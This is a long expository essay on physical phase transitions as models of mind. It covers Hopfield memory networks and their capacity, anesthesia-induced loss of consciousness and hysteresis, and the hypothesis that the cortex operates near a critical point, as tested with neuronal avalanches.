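Physicists have derived at least one ability that sounds mental, recalling a whole memory from a fragment, from a large collection of simple parts. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether memory could be a collective effect of many neurons, as magnetism is a collective effect of many spins. John Hopfield, a physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for this work, gave the example of a library reference. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should bring back the full details of a paper by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier, even if someone misspells the name as Vannier. (The paper, as it happens, is about magnets.)

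Hopfield's network is defined by a computational rule, so its units can be made of anything that follows the rule. The network still has phases in the strict sense, with a phase transition between remembering and forgetting.

### Storing and recalling a pattern

Each of the N units has the value +1 or −1, for a neuron that is firing or silent. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but ±1 makes the comparison with spins easier.) A pattern ξ is a list of N such values. To store several patterns, set the weight between units i and j to

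w_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i ξ_j,

where the sum runs over the patterns. Two units that usually agree get a positive weight, and two that usually disagree get a negative one. No unit has a connection to itself.

To recall a pattern, the network starts in some state s and updates one unit at a time, in random order. Each unit adds up its input, h_i = Σ w_ij s_j, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. If the total is zero, the unit keeps its current state.

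Eight units and two patterns are enough to see this work.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Starting state | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

The starting state is pattern A with unit 1 wrong. Units 1 and 2 agree in both patterns, so their weight is 2/8, or 1/4. Unit 1 disagrees with units 7 and 8 in both patterns, which gives weights of −1/4. It agrees with each of the others in one pattern and disagrees in the other, so those weights are zero. The input to unit 1 is therefore

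(1/4)(+1) + (−1/4)(−1) + (−1/4)(−1) = 3/4.

This is positive, so unit 1 flips to +1. Every other unit already has the sign of its input, so the network restores A whichever unit updates first.

With two errors, the network may not recover A. If units 1 and 2 both start at −1, the state is equally close to A and to the reverse of B, and the network can end up in either, depending on the order of the updates. The reverse of a stored pattern is always as stable as the pattern, because flipping every sign in the pattern leaves the weights unchanged.

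Hopfield showed that the network must come to rest by giving it an energy,

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j,

which is the energy of an Ising magnet with couplings w_ij. A unit flips only when it disagrees with its input, and the flip lowers E by twice the size of that input. In the example, E falls from −1.5 to −3. The network has a finite number of states, so E can't fall forever.

Bigger networks can recover patterns from much more damage. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stored 18 random patterns in 400 units and flipped 28 percent of the units in one pattern, and the network restored the original perfectly. But a network can also settle into states that aren't memories. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states, and about 10 percent of the runs ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

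### Overlap, noise and load

The order parameter is the overlap with a stored pattern,

m = (1/N) Σ ξ_i s_i.

It is 1 for perfect recall and close to 0 for an unrelated state. In the eight-unit example, it rises from 0.75 to 1.

The network has two control parameters, the noise T and the load α. Noise lets units sometimes take the sign opposite to their input. A unit with input h becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h/T)), so at T = 0 it always takes the sign of its input. T acts as temperature in the equations but is unrelated to the temperature of the hardware. The load α is the number of stored patterns divided by N.

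Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, analyzed the network as N goes to infinity. If the number of patterns stays fixed, α goes to zero and the overlap obeys m = tanh(m/T), the equation for the mean-field magnet. Recall therefore grows smoothly from zero as the noise T drops below 1.

If the number of patterns grows along with N, they interfere with each other. Near a stored pattern, each unit's input is a signal from that pattern plus crosstalk from all the others. For random patterns, the crosstalk follows a bell curve with variance α. At α = 0.138 it would overpower the signal in about 0.4 percent of the units, which sounds harmless. But each wrong unit sends wrong signals to the rest, which adds to the crosstalk and produces more wrong units. With no noise, Amit and colleagues found

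m = erf(m/√(2αr)), with r = 1/(1 − C)² and C = √(2/(παr)) · e^(−m²/(2αr)).

Here erf(x) is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as x grows, and r is the factor by which feedback multiplies the variance of the crosstalk. At a load of 0.138, r is about 1.5 and m is 0.967, so fewer than 2 percent of the units are wrong. At any higher load, the only solution is m = 0, so recall drops abruptly from nearly perfect to none. Ota and Taki (2026), in *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, calculate that without the feedback the threshold would be 0.64, more than four times as high.

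Amit and colleagues derived these equations with the replica method, which averages over the random patterns by imagining several copies of the network and then letting the number of copies go to zero. That step is hard to justify mathematically, and they noticed that their solution gave a slightly negative entropy at zero noise, which is impossible. Correcting this moves the threshold only from 0.1379 to 0.1382. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, reached both numbers by a different route, and notes that strict proofs guarantee recall only up to 0.113. Mathematicians have proved that the network can store a number of patterns proportional to its size, but they have not proved the exact threshold.

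### Remembering, frozen or disordered

In the disordered phase, the noise is so strong that every unit keeps flipping and spends half its time in each state. In the retrieval phase, where both noise and load are low, a network that starts near a stored pattern stays near it, apart from a few errors.

The spin-glass phase is named after alloys in which magnetic atoms, scattered at random through another metal, freeze in fixed but irregular directions. In an overloaded network, each unit similarly settles at mostly +1 or mostly −1, but the overall arrangement doesn't resemble any stored pattern.

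The overlap m is zero in both the disordered and the spin-glass phase, so physicists need another order parameter to tell them apart. They average each unit's value over time, square that average, and then average the squares over all the units. The result, q, is zero in the disordered phase, where the units keep flipping, and positive in the spin-glass phase, where they freeze in a pattern that isn't one of the stored memories.

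As the noise falls, the spin-glass phase begins at T = 1 + √α, where q grows continuously from zero, but the retrieval states appear with a jump at any load above zero. In a noiseless network, the retrieval states have the lowest energy only when α is below about 0.05. Between about 0.05 and 0.138, the spin-glass states have lower energy, but a barrier that grows in proportion to N keeps the network from reaching them. Recall therefore lasts at these loads, much as very clean water can stay liquid below 0°C, but only if the network starts close enough to the memory.

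### Does the threshold sharpen with size?

Hopfield's simulations had at most 100 units. With five patterns, the network almost always recalled them exactly. With 15, about half the patterns survived with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into very different states. This split is as expected for a rounded first-order transition, because near the threshold, recall in a small system tends to either succeed or fail badly, with few results in between.

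Leuzzi, Patti and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *A quantitative analysis of a generalized Hopfield model*, tested this with 1,000 to 5,000 units. They started the network as close as possible to a stored pattern at loads above the theoretical threshold, let it settle, and recorded the final overlap. At α = 0.15, the overlaps fell into two groups, one high and one around 0.35. The high group, which shouldn't exist in an infinite network, was smaller with 3,000 units than with 1,000. They estimated the threshold at 0.1404 ± 0.0010 by assuming that the odds of good recall fall exponentially with the number of units times the distance above the threshold.

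That is slightly above the theoretical value. They suggest that a noiseless network can get trapped in states that the theory of infinite networks leaves out. The remaining overlap of 0.35 is probably a similar effect, and it is too low to be useful as a memory.

The transition caused by noise also becomes clearer as the network grows. *A relativistic extension of Hopfield neural networks via the mechanical analogy* (2018) compares the classical network at four sizes. It finds no trace of a transition with 100 units, but the curves for larger networks, up to 2,000 units, come steadily closer to the predicted curve. *Observation of associative-memory retrieval and spin-glass phases on a photonic quantum simulator* (2026) reports all three kinds of behavior in an optical device with only ten spins, which is too few to show that a boundary is sharp.

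A larger network has a sharper transition, and adding units can also move a network across it. If a network of N units has to store 100 random patterns, its load is 100/N, which drops below 0.138 at about 725 units. A network of 500 units would fail and one of 1,000 would succeed, although both follow the same rule. If the number of patterns grew in proportion to the number of units, the load would stay the same and a bigger network wouldn't help.

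### Denser memories

The threshold of 0.138 is specific to Hopfield's rule and to random, unrelated patterns. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, considers a network that stores several noisy copies of each pattern but not the pattern itself. The network can still settle close to the originals, up to a load that depends on the number and quality of the copies.

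Apart from a constant, Hopfield's energy is −(N/2) Σ m², summed over the stored patterns, so a state with a large overlap m has a low energy. Dense associative memories use a higher power of m, which favors one strong overlap over many weak ones. For the fourth power, Ota and Taki put the storage limit at about 0.013 N³ patterns. With 1,000 units, that would be 13 million patterns, compared with 138 for Hopfield's network.

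The higher power also makes the transition discontinuous. At light load, the overlap m in the fourth-power network obeys m = tanh(m³/T), where T is the noise. When m is small, m³ is far smaller, so a weak overlap shrinks instead of growing. Good recall becomes possible only when T falls below about 0.50, and the overlap is then already about 0.89. In the same conditions, the overlap in Hopfield's network rises continuously from zero as the noise falls. *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) finds that the state with no memory remains stable at every load, so a dense network needs a good cue.

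In another version, the number of patterns can grow exponentially with N. Its update rule has the same form as attention, the operation that transformers (the networks behind today's chatbots) use to combine parts of their input. Ota and Taki find disordered, condensed and frozen phases in this model too. When the patterns' values follow a bell curve, a typical memory is never the state with the lowest free energy, though the network can stay in one for a long time. These results don't show that chatbots have the same phases, because the theory assumes random patterns and one fixed set of weights, while a transformer has learned weights that differ from layer to layer.

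### Why symmetric weights matter

Hopfield's network shares its energy function, noise, order parameter and large-N limit with a magnet. It has an energy function only because any two units affect each other equally strongly (w_ij = w_ji).

A network whose connections aren't symmetric may never settle. For example, if unit 1 copies unit 2 and unit 2 does the opposite of unit 1, updating them in turn takes the pair from (+, +) to (+, −), (−, −), (−, +) and back to (+, +). An energy that fell at every flip couldn't return to its starting value, so this pair has no energy of Hopfield's kind. Updating the units one at a time also matters, because a symmetric network that updates them all at once can alternate between two states.

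Brains don't have symmetric weights, because a synapse carries signals in one direction and there need not be another one coming back. Hopfield tested the effect of removing one of the two connections between each pair of units. The network made more errors but still had stable memories, and the signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of about √2. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes later results in which moderate random asymmetry destabilizes the spin-glass states while the memories survive. Asymmetry can therefore help, though it removes the guarantee that the network will settle.

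A Hopfield network can have distinct phases even without an energy function. *Critical Dynamics and Cyclic Memory Retrieval in Non-reciprocal Hopfield Networks* (2025) studies a network with asymmetric connections and two memories, and finds a phase in which the network cycles between the memories. The phase's boundaries become sharp as the number of neurons approaches infinity. Because there are no free energies to compare, physicists have to find the stable phase by following how the network changes over time.

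Most trained networks are even further from Hopfield's model because they pass signals forward through layers. Physicists often treat a network's training error as an energy, but Huang and Deng caution in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) that it isn't strictly one and that training need not lead to equilibrium. The analogy also concerns how the weights change during learning, whereas Hopfield's phases describe a network with fixed weights.

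### A new ability without a new ingredient

A large Hopfield network can complete a pattern, although no single unit can. The network loses this ability abruptly at a load that Amit and colleagues calculated from the weights, the update rule and the statistics of random patterns. Recall is therefore weakly emergent, like melting. This is good evidence against the idea that an abrupt new ability in a computational system must involve something beyond the system's parts.

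It is much weaker evidence about consciousness. The calculation predicts which state the network will settle into, and experience doesn't appear in it, either as an assumption or as a result. In Chalmers's terms, it solves a small version of an easy problem.

The same mathematics applies to things that few people would call minds. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, review its use in modeling how cells develop into different types and how molecules assemble themselves into structures. If being in a retrieval phase were enough for experience, a developing cell that fits the model would have experiences too. Someone who thinks consciousness is a phase of the brain could accept all of Hopfield's theory but would still need to find a different order parameter.

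## Anesthesia and the threshold of perception

The best place to look for a phase transition in consciousness is the operating room, where doctors take consciousness away and bring it back by changing one quantity, the amount of drug. Jamie Sleigh, an anesthetist in New Zealand, noticed over 20 years of practice that his patients went under abruptly rather than gradually, as if a switch in the brain had flipped at a critical dose. He and two physicists, Moira and Alistair Steyn-Ross, began developing a theory of that switch in 1997.

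Most experiments on the loss of consciousness measure the loss of responses as a stand-in for the loss of experience. Researchers record whether a person squeezes a hand on command, or whether a mouse lying on its back turns over. But people can dream without responding to anyone, and some drugs widen this gap between experience and response. For instance, ketamine produces a dissociated state with brain waves like those of dreaming sleep, according to *General anaesthesia* (Hutt, 2013).

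### A switch in a model cortex

The model that Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh (2004), in *Modelling General Anaesthesia as a First-Order Phase Transition in the Cortex*, describe represents a column of cortex, the brain's outer layer, about a millimeter across and containing about 100,000 neurons. Roughly 85 percent of cortical neurons excite the cells they connect to, and the rest inhibit them. The model tracks only the average voltage of each group. For the excitatory neurons, the average h changes according to

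τ dh/dt = (h_rest − h) + E − λI,

where h_rest is the resting voltage, τ is a time constant, and E and I are the excitatory and inhibitory inputs. The inhibitory neurons have a similar equation. Both inputs depend on how fast the neurons fire, which depends on their voltages, so activity feeds back on itself.

Propofol, a common anesthetic, holds certain channels in a neuron open for longer, which prolongs each inhibitory pulse. The control parameter λ is the factor by which the pulse lengthens. The average voltage h serves as the order parameter, although it jumps between two nonzero values, as density does when water boils.

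When λ is between about 0.3 and 1.53, the equations have three steady states. In one the neurons fire rapidly, in another they are nearly silent, and the third, in between, is unstable. As λ rises, the cortex stays in the active state until 1.53, where that state disappears and the voltage drops. As λ falls, the cortex stays quiet until 0.28. The model therefore predicts hysteresis, meaning that a patient should wake at a lower dose than the one that made her unconscious.

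The shape of the prediction is more useful than its exact values, which are hard to believe. A factor of 1 leaves the inhibitory pulses at their normal length, so waking at a factor of 0.28 would require less inhibition than a drug-free brain has, unless random input returned the cortex to the waking state sooner.

The model also predicts that brain activity will fluctuate more, and more slowly, as the switch approaches. A simpler equation shows why. Let x be the level of activity and c the dose, with

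dx/dt = x − x³ − c.

When c is 0, the system has stable states at x = 1 and x = −1. The upper one disappears when c reaches 0.385, and the lower one when c falls to −0.385. A small disturbance to the upper state dies away at the rate 3x² − 1, which is 2 when c is 0 but only 0.19 when c is 0.38. At c = 0.38, disturbances last about ten times as long, and random noise of the same strength produces about ten times the variance.

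The phase-transition model could explain why people's EEG (the electrical activity recorded from the scalp) often surges just before they lose consciousness, which had puzzled anesthetists because the drug is supposed to quiet the brain. In Karel Kuizenga's propofol recordings, the surge came at 7–8 milligrams per liter of blood as people went under, and a second surge came at 1.5–3 as they woke, even after a correction for the drug's two-minute delay in reaching the brain. E. R. John and colleagues found that, in 176 patients, signals from different parts of the scalp became more alike just before loss of consciousness and again at recovery, which also fits the model.

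But the EEG can surge without the cortex jumping into anesthesia. Hutt describes a model by Bojak and Liley in which the surge occurs during a smooth transition, and another by Hutt and Longtin in which the transition can be smooth or abrupt. The real surge also moves from high frequencies to low ones, which the slowing of fluctuations doesn't fully explain. Hysteresis is a better test for a jump, because Bojak and Liley's model predicts none except that caused by the drug's delay in reaching the brain.

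### Waking at a lower dose

In *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, Friedman, Sun and colleagues (2010) looked for hysteresis in mice and fruit flies breathing anesthetic gas. A mouse counted as anesthetized when it stopped turning over from its back, and a fly when it stopped moving for five minutes. They fitted one dose-response curve for animals going under and another for animals recovering, and compared the midpoints.

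| Animal and gas | Midpoint going under (% of air) | Midpoint recovering (% of air) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, halothane | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Mouse, isoflurane | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Fly, halothane | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Fly, isoflurane | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Mouse without noradrenaline, isoflurane | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Fly with a *Shaker* mutation, isoflurane | 0.49 | 0.47 |

A mouse breathing 0.4 percent halothane can be awake or anesthetized, depending on which state it was in before. Friedman and colleagues call this resistance to changing state "neural inertia" and interpret it as evidence of a first-order phase transition.

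The last two rows show that genes can widen or narrow the gap. Compared with their siblings, mice that cannot make noradrenaline, a chemical that promotes wakefulness, go under at a slightly lower dose and wake only at a far lower one. When the experimenters restored noradrenaline in the brain alone, the two midpoints returned to 0.86 and 0.79. The *Shaker* mutation, which makes flies sleep less, almost eliminates their hysteresis.

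The table gives less support to a universal switch for consciousness. In normal mice, the gap is large for halothane and small for isoflurane, so it depends heavily on the drug. Nobody knows whether flies have experiences, and the hysteresis seen in flies may involve only wakefulness or movement, which people can lose while still dreaming.

In *Characterization of Phase Transition in the Thalamocortical System during Anesthesia-Induced Loss*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the brain's own activity changes abruptly under anesthesia. They recorded from the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, in ten mice walking on a slow treadmill. They delivered ketamine and xylazine through a tube to avoid touching the animals. Their order parameter was the share of recording sites whose slow waves matched a template from deep anesthesia. It changed smoothly, though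 with hysteresis, and they concluded that the transition was continuous, contrary to the Steyn-Ross prediction.

This result isn't decisive either. Hwang and colleagues fitted smooth S-shaped curves, which can be steep but can't represent a sudden jump. They also used a model to estimate the drug's level in the brain instead of measuring it. They set the model's rates from the times at which each mouse stopped and resumed moving, so errors in the model could produce or distort a hysteresis loop. Their order parameter also diverged from behavior, leaving its plateau almost nine minutes before the mice began to move again.

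### Slow drugs and random switching

Anesthetists have long had a simpler explanation of hysteresis. Propofol takes two to four minutes to pass from the blood into the brain, so the brain contains less drug than a blood test suggests while the dose is rising, and more while it is falling. People could therefore lose and regain consciousness at the same brain concentration and still appear to show hysteresis.

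Researchers usually correct for this by adding an imaginary compartment to their model of the body and adjusting its delay until the loop closes. Hutt objects that the procedure assumes there is no real hysteresis, so it may correct too much.

Animal experiments partly address the worry. Friedman and colleagues found significantly more of the gas in mouse brains at the midpoint for going under than at the midpoint for recovery. If delay were the whole explanation, the amounts would have been equal. *Development and validation of brain target controlled infusion of propofol in mice* also notes genetic evidence that blocking orexin, another wake-promoting chemical, affects recovery but leaves induction relatively unchanged, which slow diffusion alone would not explain.

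The evidence is weaker in people. *Evidence of hysteresis in propofol pharmacodynamics* (2017) reports that 19 volunteers seemed to lose and regain responsiveness at different propofol concentrations, but warns that its seven-minute steps may have been too short for the drug to settle. In *Test of neural inertia in humans during general anaesthesia* (2018), Kuizenga, Colin and colleagues gave 36 volunteers four sessions each with different drug combinations and measured the propofol in their blood. Whether they detected neural inertia depended partly on the endpoint they used, such as responsiveness, reaction to pain or a feature of the EEG. *The Inert Brain* suggests that some of the effect is the grogginess people also feel after ordinary sleep.

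Another explanation is that hysteresis is real but arises from chance. In *Analysis of stochastic fluctuations in responsiveness is a critical step*, McKinstry-Wu, Wasilczuk and colleagues (2019) kept 20 mice at 0.6 percent isoflurane for two hours, then spent another two hours testing every three minutes whether each mouse could turn over. On average 44 percent could, but every mouse switched between passing and failing even though the dose was constant. A mouse that had failed one test was more likely to fail the next, so the animals tended to stay in their current state. The same was true of 72 zebrafish larvae in a propofol solution.

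Alex Proekt and Andrew Hudson had already proposed a model that fits this behavior. They picture the brain's state as a particle jiggling in a landscape with two wells, one for waking and one for anesthesia. The drug sets the depths of the wells, and noise occasionally knocks the particle from one into the other.

Such switching creates hysteresis in a group of animals. Suppose every animal, awake or anesthetized, has a 10 percent chance of switching states in each three-minute interval. One group starts awake and another anesthetized, both at the same constant dose. After 15 minutes, 66 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second are awake. After an hour, the figures are 51 and 49 percent. The groups differ at first because of their histories, but the difference disappears over time.

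In *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time* (2022), Wasilczuk, Meng and McKinstry-Wu tested for this fading. They brought six mice to 0.6 percent isoflurane twice, once from a lower dose and once from a higher one. In separate mice, the gas in the brain had settled within 12 minutes of a change, so they waited 30 minutes. A program trained on each mouse's earlier recordings could still identify from the EEG whether the dose had been raised or lowered, with better than chance accuracy. Over the next 100 minutes, its accuracy fell in five of the six mice and rose in the other.

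That is good evidence that history matters after the drug has settled, but weaker evidence that the effect fades, because a program trained on early recordings would also do worse on later ones if the EEG simply drifted.

In his lecture *Origins of Anesthetic Hysteresis*, Proekt argues against the idea that small changes in the drug level or noises in the room cause the switches. An outside cause should affect the whole cortex at once, he says, but recordings show that different sites switch only loosely together. His argument is reasonable, but it also weakens the idea of one switch for the whole brain. If patches of cortex change state at different times, a single average may hide what is happening.

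### Explosive synchronization

Another group of researchers thinks the jump lies in how rhythms in different parts of the brain synchronize. In most model networks, synchrony spreads gradually as the coupling between units gets stronger, but in explosive synchronization the network jumps from disorder to synchrony, with hysteresis.

The models used to study the brain produce this jump with feedback. Each unit is an oscillator, and the pull from its neighbors is multiplied by R^Z, where R measures synchrony from 0 to 1 and Z sets the strength of the feedback. With Z = 2, the pull is 1 percent of its full strength when R is 0.1 and 81 percent when R is 0.9, so synchrony is hard to start and hard to stop. *Proximity to explosive synchronization determines network collapse and recovery trajectories* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares this persistence to an audience that has begun clapping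 in unison and keeps going until the house lights come on.

In *Functional and Topological Conditions for Explosive Synchronization Develop in Human Brain Networks*, Kim, Mashour and colleagues (2016) recorded EEG from seven people under the anesthetic gas sevoflurane, giving each dose 15 minutes to settle first. The EEG networks met four conditions that, in other networks, favor explosive synchronization, an abrupt jump into synchrony. One was a larger difference in frequency between connected sites. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that the jump occurs.

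In a second study, *Mechanisms of hysteresis in human brain networks during transitions of consciousness* (2018), Kim, Moon and colleagues analyzed 15 people given ketamine and seven given sevoflurane. They measured how strongly each person's EEG sites were linked and how closely the pattern of links resembled the waking one. Plotted against each other at four stages, from before the drug to after recovery, the two measures traced a loop, which was largest for rhythms of 9–11 cycles per second. A model with 78 brain regions and the feedback term also produced hysteresis.

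The loop in the EEG shows that the network took different paths into and out of anesthesia, but it isn't quite the hysteresis that Friedman and colleagues measured, because its axes don't include the dose. In the ketamine group, the induction recording came from a slow, low-dose infusion, while the recovery recording followed a single large injection. Different drug levels might explain some of the difference between the paths.

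Lee and colleagues found in simulations that networks closer to explosive synchronization left their normal state faster when disturbed and took longer to return. They therefore made the riskier prediction that people with such networks would lose consciousness quickly and regain it slowly.

They tested this on 16 healthy people who received propofol. Using three minutes of resting EEG recorded before the drug, they calculated how well synchrony at one moment predicted synchrony a tenth of a second later in each of many short windows, then measured how often the results took extreme values. In the simulations, extreme values were more common closer to explosive synchronization. In the 16 people, the frequency of extreme values had a correlation of −0.67 with the time to loss of response and 0.59 with the time to recovery, both in the predicted direction. Standard measures of distance from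 a critical point didn't predict either time.

This is the most interesting result of the group because it connects a waking measurement with something that happens later. But 16 people is a small sample, only one frequency band gave reliable results, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not mathematically derived a link between extreme values and explosive synchronization. They kept the modeled drug concentration in the brain the same for everyone without measuring it, so differences in how people absorb propofol could have affected the results. The same statistic predicted how fast 39 national stock markets fell and recovered around 2008, with correlations of −0.40 and 0.49. If the method works, it applies to abrupt changes in networks generally, including networks that presumably have no experiences.

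### A picture passed through a network

The physicist and anesthesiologist Yan Xu and colleagues reproduced the main EEG changes with far fewer assumptions. Physics World's *Do general anaesthetics trigger a phase transition in the brain?* (2015) describes their model, in which a signal arrives at a node in the thalamus and spreads through layers of cortex. A single number p, based on percolation theory, sets how easily information passes between connected nodes, and more anesthetic lowers p.

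Lowering p shifts the simulated waves to lower frequencies and higher amplitudes, synchronizes distant areas more closely, and increases power at the front of the brain. The team also sent a photograph of Albert Einstein through the network. At p = 0.38 the output was clearly recognizable as Einstein, but at p = 0.32 it showed little more than a vague head with hair.

The demonstration shows that a small change in connections can sharply reduce how much information gets through. It doesn't show that the network sees anything at 0.38, since the person looking at the output does the recognizing. Sleigh, who had built an earlier model of this kind, told Physics World that he was "not sure that it solves the 'hard problem'" of consciousness. Peter McClintock, another physicist, pointed out that the model will be useful in practice only if someone finds a way to measure p in a patient.

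Xu's model and the Steyn-Ross model also differ in the type of transition. In ordinary percolation, the connected cluster grows continuously from the threshold, and the threshold is the same in both directions. Xu's model would therefore need something more to explain why a mouse wakes at a lower dose than the one that put it under. Both models can produce EEG patterns like those seen under anesthesia, which suggests that the EEG alone won't settle which is right.

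### Seeing a faint stimulus

A smaller version of the switch occurs in people who are awake. Researchers can flash the same picture repeatedly, so faintly that people notice it only about half the time, and compare brain activity when they notice it with activity when they don't. *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness* reviews such experiments and concludes that activity in the first sensory areas of the cortex isn't enough for conscious perception, which is accompanied by widespread activity in frontal, parietal and temporal areas. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux call the sudden spread of activity "ignition".

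Here the control parameter is the strength of the stimulus, and the order parameter is the widespread activity that follows it. *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology are consistent with large-scale brain* (2017) connects ignition with thresholds for sustained activity in a model of the brain's wiring. As with anesthesia, the choice of order parameter needs defending. A person who sees the stimulus usually also has to remember and report it, which may cause some of the extra activity.

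According to *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025), the mouse cortex responds to a touch on the whiskers in two stages, and the later stage becomes more likely as anesthesia gets lighter. That looks like ignition returning. But in awake mice, touching the whiskers caused only a brief, local response, which became widespread and long-lasting under a low dose of isoflurane. So widespread activity alone can't be the mark of a conscious perception.

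Ignition also concerns a different threshold. Someone who misses the faint picture is still conscious of the room, so crossing this threshold changes only what the person experiences.

### Bifurcation or phase transition?

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ − c has a jump, hysteresis and growing fluctuations, but only one variable. Mathematicians call the sudden disappearance of its upper state a bifurcation, meaning a change in the number or stability of an equation's steady states as a parameter varies. Proekt notes that two model neurons, or even a single real one, are enough to produce two stable states. A phase transition, by contrast, needs a great many parts, because it must become sharper as their number grows.

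A system can have both a bifurcation and a phase transition. The mean-field magnet's equation, m = tanh(m·Tc/T), bifurcates at the critical temperature, and because the equation becomes exact as the number of spins goes to infinity, the bifurcation is also a phase transition. The Steyn-Ross model might be similar, since it replaces 100,000 neurons with their averages. But its equations contain the number of connections each neuron receives, not the number of neurons, so they can't show whether the jump sharpens as the number of neurons grows. Hou, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *A Mechanistic Neural Field Theory of How Anesthesia Suppresses Consciousness*, also treat the loss of consciousness as an abrupt change in equations for averages.

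The Steyn-Ross group's *Toward a theory of the general-anesthetic-induced phase transition of the cerebral cortex* (2001) predicts that the cortex's entropy drops suddenly at loss of consciousness, with a release of something analogous to latent heat. This describes the jump in thermodynamic terms but doesn't establish that the jump depends on large numbers.

A large magnet below its critical temperature almost never reverses by chance, but mice at a constant dose of isoflurane switch states at random within minutes. If their brains have two phases in the physicist's sense, the barrier between those phases is low, perhaps because the brain behaves like a modest number of loosely connected patches rather than millions of neurons acting together.

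McKinstry-Wu and colleagues also found similar amounts of noise driving the switches in mice and zebrafish larvae, although a mouse's brain has hundreds of times as many neurons as a larva's. In a simple magnet, that difference in size would make reversals vastly rarer. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two species received different drugs and took different tests. Repeating the comparison with one drug and one test, in brains or slices of cortex of several sizes, would directly test for finite-size scaling.

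Loss of consciousness may involve more than one kind of transition. *A Landau-Ginzburg Phenomenology of Sleep-Stage Transitions* (2026) proposes different types of transition for different boundaries between sleep stages, with an EEG test for each. The same person could fall asleep through a continuous transition and lose consciousness under propofol through a discontinuous one.

Whether or not they are abrupt, these changes of state occur in brains that were already able to be conscious. The volunteers had the same neurons throughout, and the drug changed only how those neurons affected one another. Anesthesia therefore resembles heating a kettle rather than enlarging an atomic pile, and it provides no evidence that consciousness first appears when a brain or network reaches a certain size.

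## Does the waking cortex sit near a critical point?

Many neuroscientists think the waking cortex sits at the boundary between two phases, near the critical point of a continuous transition. This is the critical-brain hypothesis, and some of its supporters think being near the boundary makes a brain conscious. Alternatively, if anesthesia moves a brain from one phase to another, being awake could itself be a phase, as being liquid is for water.

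### Avalanches in a dish

In 2003 Beggs and Plenz looked for critical behavior in cultures and slices of rat cortex on an 8-by-8 grid of electrodes. The cultures were active on their own, but according to *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, the slices stayed silent until the experimenters added drugs that mimic two of the brain's chemical signals. The activity came in bursts separated by silence. Beggs and Plenz called each burst a neuronal avalanche and measured its size by counting the electrode signals in it.

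The probability of an avalanche of size S was roughly proportional to S^(−3/2), so avalanches of 100 signals were about 32 times rarer than avalanches of 10. Beggs and Plenz also estimated the branching ratio, the average number of new signals that each signal sets off, and found it was close to 1. The branching ratio is the neural counterpart of the multiplication factor k in an atomic pile.

A branching ratio of 1 explains the exponent of 3/2. We can follow an avalanche by counting the neurons that have fired but whose effects we haven't yet traced. Each time we trace one neuron's effects, the count falls by one and then rises by the number of neurons that neuron set off. The avalanche ends when the count reaches zero. If each neuron sets off one other on average, the count is a random walk with no trend, and the chance that it first reaches zero at step S falls as S^(−3/2). If the ratio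 is below 1, the count drifts downward and very large avalanches become exponentially rare, while a ratio above 1 means that some avalanches never end.

The control parameter in this picture is the branching ratio. The order parameter is the firing rate that a very large network can sustain without any input. This rate is zero when the branching ratio is below 1 and grows smoothly as the ratio rises above 1.

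A network could benefit from being near this point. One extra spike leads to an average of 10 spikes in total when the ratio is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99, so faint signals have a larger effect as the ratio approaches 1. Above 1, activity can run away. The network may also have a wider dynamic range, which is the range of stimulus strengths it can tell apart. In simple models, the response to a weak stimulus is proportional to the stimulus strength when the network is below the critical point, and to the square root of that strength when the network is at the critical point. If we ignore saturation, raising the response from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum takes a stimulus 9 times as strong in the first case and 81 times as strong in the second. Varley, Sporns and colleagues (2020), in *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*, cite recordings and simulations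 that support the wider dynamic range, and others in which critical systems store and transmit information best.

These are advantages in processing signals. The tissue in which Beggs and Plenz found avalanches presumably had no experiences at all.

### Two models that pass the test

A power law in the avalanche sizes is weak evidence of criticality. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen says that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise." He preferred a stricter test. Suppose that avalanche sizes follow S^(−τ), durations follow T^(−α), and the average size of an avalanche of duration T grows as T^γ. At a critical point, theory predicts that

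γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

For a critical branching process, τ is 3/2 and α is 2, so γ is 2. Hengen called this exponent relation the only true signature of criticality found so far.

Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, applied the test to two simulated systems that are not critical. One was the Brunel network, a standard model of excitatory and inhibitory spiking neurons. The other was a simpler model in which spikes occur at random at a rate that drifts up and down. They copied the procedure of a 2019 study led by Antonio Fontenele, which had found signs of criticality in awake and anesthetized mammals, reptile nervous tissue and cultured slices of rat cortex. All 32,000 simulated avalanche distributions they checked passed as power laws. Both models also satisfied the exponent relation over a range of data cutoffs.

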